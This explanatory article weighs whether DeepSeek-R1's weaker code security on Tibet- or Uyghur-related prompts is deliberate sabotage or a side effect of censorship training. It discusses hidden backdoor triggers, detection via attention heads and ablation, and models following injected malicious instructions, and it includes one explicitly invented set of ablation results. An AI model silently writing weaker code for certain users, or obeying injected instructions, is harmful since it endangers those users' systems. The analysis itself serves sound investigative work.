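The head would be strong evidence of sabotage only if unintended effects almost never produced one. To raise the probability of sabotage from 2.6% to 50%, such a head would have to be 38 times as likely in a sabotaged model as in one whose code got worse unintentionally. If 60% of sabotaged models had such a head, no more than about 1.6% of the others could have one.

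The censorship-only copies described earlier could help estimate that figure, but eight copies wouldn't be enough. If none of the eight developed a Tibet-specific head, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1.6% would take about 190 copies, none with such a head. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kind of censorship training the investigator had tried.

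A clean result has limits too. Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, so finding no suspicious head wouldn't clear DeepSeek.

### Chinese legal requirements

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, include a requirement to uphold core socialist values, which gives DeepSeek an obvious reason to train its models to censor. Help Net Security reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China must also approve every generative AI service in the country.

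These requirements explain why a developer would intend to control what a model says about Tibet, but they don't include producing insecure code. Article 4 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and region, and worse code for Uyghurs would seem to violate that.

Article 2 exempts research and applications that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. The legal pressure therefore applies most clearly to DeepSeek's app and API in China. A company that publishes the same model abroad would pass on the effects of its domestic training even if it had no plan to influence foreign users.

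### Training records, later models and the developer's response

Internal records would be much better evidence than the law. Any security test results that DeepSeek broke down by customer could show when it learned of the effect. Its exact reward criteria and its instructions to the people who wrote sample answers could show what it was aiming for. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes the kinds of reward it used, including rewards for correct, helpful and harmless answers, but the company hasn't published R1's training examples. CrowdStrike notes that providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the Chinese authorities, so a description may exist that outsiders can't see.

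*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek of using outputs from American models to train R1 and V3, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Beijing has dismissed such claims. If the accusation is correct, DeepSeek deliberately copied capabilities, but that has no direct bearing on whether it wanted its models to write insecure code.

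If the same effect appeared in several DeepSeek releases, a one-off accident would be less likely, but a company that reused its censorship data would also repeat an unintended effect. Comparing different companies' models could be more useful, because a government order to weaken code for foreign adversaries might leave a similar pattern in several of them. Booz Allen's test, with figures from Help Net Security and Fox News, gives a rough comparison.

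| Model | Refusals on politically sensitive coding tasks | Change in vulnerabilities for a US government user |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80% | +20% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 54% | +130% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | About the same |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8% | +5% |

The wide spread between models doesn't look like the result of a uniform order, though companies could have followed one to different degrees. There is also no clear link to censorship. The two models that refused most had the largest increases, but randomly assigning the increases to the four models would match the refusal ranking at least this well about 21% of the time. Booz Allen describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment.

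None of the four Chinese developers responded to Fox News, and DeepSeek didn't respond to Semafor when it reported on the censorship in DeepSeek's models. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company might decline to comment whether or not it had done anything wrong. It would be more informative if DeepSeek published its own tests with the trigger phrases, or fixed the effect and explained how.

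### What companies, the press and officials have concluded

In its report, CrowdStrike calls it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, used stronger language in comments quoted by Underhill (2025) in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, calling the effect "a supply-chain risk" and R1 a "Loyal Language Model". An unintended effect can be a supply-chain risk, but "loyal" suggests that the model serves someone's purpose, which the tests don't show.

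VentureBeat went further, writing that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance" and that "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." DeepSeek very likely knew that it was training a model to censor, but CrowdStrike presented no evidence that DeepSeek knew about the insecure code. VentureBeat also reported that the flaws disappeared when a neutral website replaced the Uyghur one, but according to CrowdStrike, the neutral versions still had flaws, though much milder ones.

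The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, bases its argument in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) on a similar confusion. The brief states that researchers found vulnerabilities appearing only after R1 had finished reasoning, and infers that bias rather than poor training data was responsible. CrowdStrike described that pattern for refusals, not for vulnerabilities. Even if the flaws did appear only then, a half-suppressed refusal could explain the timing without anyone having intended the flaws.

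The public summary of Booz Allen's study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, describes the vulnerabilities as "highly obfuscated", which could suggest that someone hid them. In its more detailed description, the company says the flaws often lay beneath code that looked correct, which is also true of many flaws that human programmers leave by accident. The company acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show that anyone inserted the flaws deliberately.

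Some politicians have treated the finding as evidence about the Chinese state. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Politico it showed that the Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thinks this is not entirely justified from a narrow technical point of view. Other US officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for extracting users' data, which would be a different problem from insecure code. Semafor reports that no solid evidence has ever shown that these backdoors exist.

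US government evaluations don't resolve the question of intent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. The weak resistance to attackers could reflect less security training, and the second result concerns censorship.

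In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If CrowdStrike's finding holds up, this conclusion reasonably describes it, but the conclusion could be true even if nobody intended the differences.

### Acting on the risk without settling intent

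A missing login check is equally dangerous whether or not anyone intended it, so users can decide what to do without knowing DeepSeek's purpose. If 1% of a company's coding requests mention Tibet or a similar trigger, and the true effect is 8.2 percentage points, the company's overall vulnerability rate rises from 19% to about 19.08%. That company would benefit far more from reviewing all its generated code than from avoiding the trigger. An organisation that mentions Tibet in every prompt would face the full increase, and could reasonably leave the name out or use another model.

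Intent matters more for how long these precautions will work. If the insecure code is a side effect of training, testing the known phrases may be enough. But a developer who wanted insecure code could have added triggers that nobody has thought to test, or could change the triggers in the next release.

Governments can also act on other grounds. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing "multiple threat vectors". Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports concerns that include servers in China and the authorities' potential access to sensitive data. These concerns don't depend on sabotage, but they apply more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to a copy of R1 on an American server.

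The House committees argue that waiting would be costly, comparing Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. That argument doesn't depend on intent either, but it doesn't show that excluding models by country is the best way to get secure code. Booz Allen's recommendation to block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure would exclude Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest vulnerability score in the company's own test.

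### How to word a finding

An investigator's conclusion should name the version of the model, give both rates and say which claims the tests reached. With the invented ablation results used earlier, it might read:

In this copy of DeepSeek-R1, 27.2% of programs for customers in Tibet had a severe security flaw, compared with 19.0% for customers in Norway (3,000 programs each). Removing a direction associated with political sensitivity lowered the Tibet rate to 20.0% and left the Norway rate unchanged. Removing matched control directions had little effect, so most of the extra flaws appear to depend on this direction. We have not established what training produced it. These results do not show whether DeepSeek knew of the effect or intended it.

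If copies trained only on censored answers developed a similar gap, the investigator could replace the sentence on training with "Censorship training can produce a similar effect in a related model, which makes it a plausible cause here." The investigator still could not conclude that censorship training caused the effect in R1.

Word choice also matters. "Writes more flawed code" describes what the tests measured, while "injects vulnerabilities" and "sabotages" imply a purpose. "Backdoor" does too, because most readers will assume somebody installed it.

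The final sentence should change only if there is evidence about the developer. For example, an authenticated internal test from March 2025 that showed the gap would justify writing that DeepSeek knew of the effect by then, two months after releasing R1, but not that DeepSeek had wanted it.
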